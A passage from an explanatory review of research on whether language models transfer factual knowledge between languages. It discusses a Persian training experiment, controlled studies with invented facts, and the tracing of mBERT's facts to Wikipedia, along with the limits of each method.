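Here *Y* is 1 if the model answers correctly in Persian. $X_{en}$ and $X_{fa}$ record whether the fact is available in the English and Persian training text, and *M* records whether clues allow a guess. The word *do* means that researchers set a value themselves rather than observing it. By removing the subjects, they set $X_{fa}$ to 0 for both famous and obscure facts, so famous facts are no longer more likely to appear in the Persian training text. The hard wrong answers are meant to bring *M* close to 0.

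The researchers couldn't set $X_{en}$ to 0 because that would have meant training a second English model without these facts, so they estimated the last term instead. Transfer adds about 12 points if that term equals random guessing (20%), or about six if it equals the English-only model's score (26%).

Gaber and colleagues could control both languages because they had invented their facts. They gave 16 groups of facts different combinations of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 mentions in the two languages, and fitted

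$$\text{acc}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ count a fact's mentions in languages *A* and *B*. Their figure of 0.9% for English and Arabic is the ratio $\beta_B / \beta_A$, averaged over both directions. The straight line is a simplification, since the first mentions of a fact help more than later ones.

Guo and colleagues object that models may connect invented facts only weakly to what they already know, which would make transfer look worse than it is. The Persian experiment used real facts and also found little transfer. The two results are reasonably consistent, because if an English mention adds very little to a model's knowledge in another language, only knowledge about subjects with a great many English mentions will transfer. The Persian model, like Gaber and colleagues' models, is far smaller than current commercial systems.

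### Tracing mBERT's facts to Wikipedia

Researchers had earlier asked the same question about mBERT, whose training text they could search because it was Wikipedia. In *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba split Wikipedia articles from just before mBERT's release into passages of at most 512 tokens, the most that mBERT can read at once. For each mLAMA fact, they checked whether the subject and object occurred together in any passage in the language of the prompt.

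They combined this with their comparison of neurons to describe three ways mBERT holds a fact. An independent fact activates different neurons in different languages. A shared fact activates similar neurons, and mBERT could have learned it from each language's own Wikipedia. A transferred fact is one that mBERT gets right in a language whose Wikipedia doesn't seem to contain it.

Many of the facts without a source could be guessed from a name, such as that Sega owns Sega Sports R&D. Few were as hard to guess as the fact that *Crime & Punishment* first aired on NBC. The researchers conclude that mBERT transfers facts between languages, but not often.

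Even this small number could be too high, as the Persian experiment suggests, because the model there learned facts from text in which no sentence named both the subject and the object. Searching passages of up to 512 tokens finds more than searching single sentences, but mBERT could still have learned a fact from several passages. The search for exact names probably also missed some sentences in Albanian and Slovenian, two of the three languages with the clearest cases of transfer, because both change the endings of names. The search could also count a fact as present when it is absent, because two names can occur in the same passage without any statement of the fact.

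Kassner and colleagues had inferred from mLAMA's uneven scores that mBERT stores entities separately for each language. The training experiments are better evidence that models learn many facts language by language, at least when the two languages use different scripts. They don't prove this for mBERT, which the researchers didn't retrain, or for pairs such as English and Dutch, where mBERT's correct answers overlapped most. As with mLAMA's scores, a wrong answer in Persian may only mean that the model can't retrieve the fact when given a Persian name.
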